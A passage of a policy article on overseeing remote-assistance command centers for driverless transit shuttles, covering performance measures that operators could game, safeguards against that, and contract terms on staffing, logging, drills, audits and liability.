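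Calling agents drivers could also let a company pass the blame for a poor screen or an understaffed shift to a worker who saw the scene only briefly. Koopman warns against blaming crashes on "semi-disposable remote assistants." It would be fairer to hold the company responsible for its agents' answers and reserve personal penalties for misconduct, such as working drunk or deliberately ignoring a request. A transit agency can do this by contract without first settling who counts as a driver.

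### Ten measures and how to game them

Rudin and colleagues propose ten measures of a command center's performance, prepared with help from the industry, that avoid the problem with counting requests. But once a company's payment or reputation depends on a number, its staff may find ways to improve the number without improving the service.

| Measure | How a company could game it | A safeguard |
|---|---|---|
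| Time to get a stopped vehicle moving | Move it a few feet to stop the clock, or blame traffic | Count repeated stops nearby as one |
| Visits to recover vehicles | Ask police or passersby to move the vehicle | Count every time anyone moves it by hand |
| Disruptions to emergency crews | Count only formal complaints | Use the fire and police departments' records |
| Collisions soon after an agent helped | Choose a very short time window | Include any collision on a path an agent approved |
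| Stops ordered by an agent | Discourage agents from ordering stops | Review each one, but set no target |
| Time to send an order to avoid an area | Start the clock when staff log the call | Use the time of the city's call |
| Entries into avoided areas | Draw the area too small | Let the fire department set the boundary |
| Repeats of a known problem | Give each repeat a new name | Have an outsider classify incidents |
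| Command center downtime | Call a barely staffed center "open" | Make unannounced test calls |
| Fleet downtime | Keep running in a flood | Exclude suspensions for safety |

Discouraging agents from ordering stops would be the most dangerous of these. An agent who sees a shuttle heading toward a fire scene shouldn't have to think about how a stop would affect the monthly figures. Penalizing fleet downtime could be almost as harmful, since it would reward a manager for waiting to suspend service during a power cut like San Francisco's.

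Companies could also manipulate the averages. Rudin and colleagues recommend dividing each count by miles driven, fleet size or number of agents. An operator could halve its rate of incidents per mile by running empty shuttles on quiet mornings. An agency should therefore also look at incidents per passenger trip and per hour of service, with separate figures for evenings and bad weather.

They prefer to report the full range of stop times rather than count only the stops longer than two minutes. If 90 stops last one minute and 10 last half an hour, the average is about four minutes, though no stop lasted that long. An agency needs to know about the 10 long stops because they left passengers stranded.

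Of the ten measures, only repeats of a known problem would be likely to catch the Austin incident, and only if somebody counted it as the same problem that led to the recall. The incident involved no crash, recovery or emergency crew, and the robotaxi's stop was probably short. An agency should add an eleventh measure, the share of agents' answers that were wrong. An outside reviewer could check 100 randomly chosen answers a month. If the reviewer found no serious errors in one month, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, but a full year without one would lower that limit to 0.25%.

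### What the contract should require

Markey could only ask companies for their figures, but a transit agency can refuse to hire a company that won't disclose them, at least if it has more than one bidder. The agency could agree to keep commercially sensitive details from the public while still seeing them and sharing them with regulators and investigators.

| Requirement | Before removing attendants | Afterward |
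|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Test the planned crew with an agent on a break | Repeat the test when the fleet, route or software changes |
| Response times | Measure the busiest hour and a staged mass stoppage | Report the worst hour every week |
| Logs | Check that the agency can replay an agent's decision | Give the agency direct access |
| Drills | Practice with police, fire and ambulance crews | Repeat, sometimes without warning |
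| Outside audit | Test wrong answers as well as procedures | Review random answers every month |
| Attendants | Agree who can bring them back, and how fast | Keep enough trained people available |

The staffing requirement should state how many agents are on duty, what else they do and how many other services they cover. Otherwise, a company could pass the test with two agents watching 14 shuttles, then give the same agents another town's fleet a month later. The contract should require the agency's approval for that change.

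Response times need an equally exact definition. The clock should start when the shuttle or passenger asks for help and stop when a person who can help begins to respond, not when a recorded message plays. A weekly figure can hide delays during the most critical hour. The example fleet makes about 420 requests a week. If its center were late for all 20 requests in a mass stoppage but answered the other 400 on time, it would still meet a target of answering 95% of the week's requests on time.

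A useful log records the question, the agent's answer, the video the agent saw, the delay and what the shuttle did next. It should also include the software version and the number of requests the agent was handling. May Mobility told Markey that it doesn't keep the raw data streamed to its agents after a session ends, although it records their screens. An agency should find out whether those recordings are clear enough to show a stop arm or a traffic light. It can protect passengers' privacy by deleting routine cabin video quickly and keeping it longer only after an incident.

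Emergency drills should include difficult requests, such as a firefighter calling from beside a shuttle with no steering wheel and asking the agent to move it 20 feet. The agency should time how long the caller takes to reach someone who can act on the request, since someone who only takes a message might still meet a target for answering calls.

The auditor should report to the agency, even if the operator pays for the audit. An auditor who checks training records and written procedures can catch a center ignoring its own rules but may miss rules that don't work. The auditor should therefore insert false requests into a simulator, compare the logs with the fire department's records and interview agents without their managers present.

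The contract also has to specify who pays after a mistake. The operator could accept responsibility for its agents' answers, and the ADS developer for how the vehicle uses them. Insurance could pay an injured person before the two companies agree on their shares. This arrangement protects the agency's budget, but it may not stop a passenger from suing the agency, which chose the service and put its name on it.

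The agency should be able to bring attendants back without proving that the operator was at fault, because the investigation of a serious incident can take a year or more. One named official should be able to give the order the same day. At the prices used earlier, attendants for all 14 shuttles would cost about €19,000 a week. If the contract doesn't settle who pays for them, the official may hesitate, and the operator will have a reason to argue against the order.
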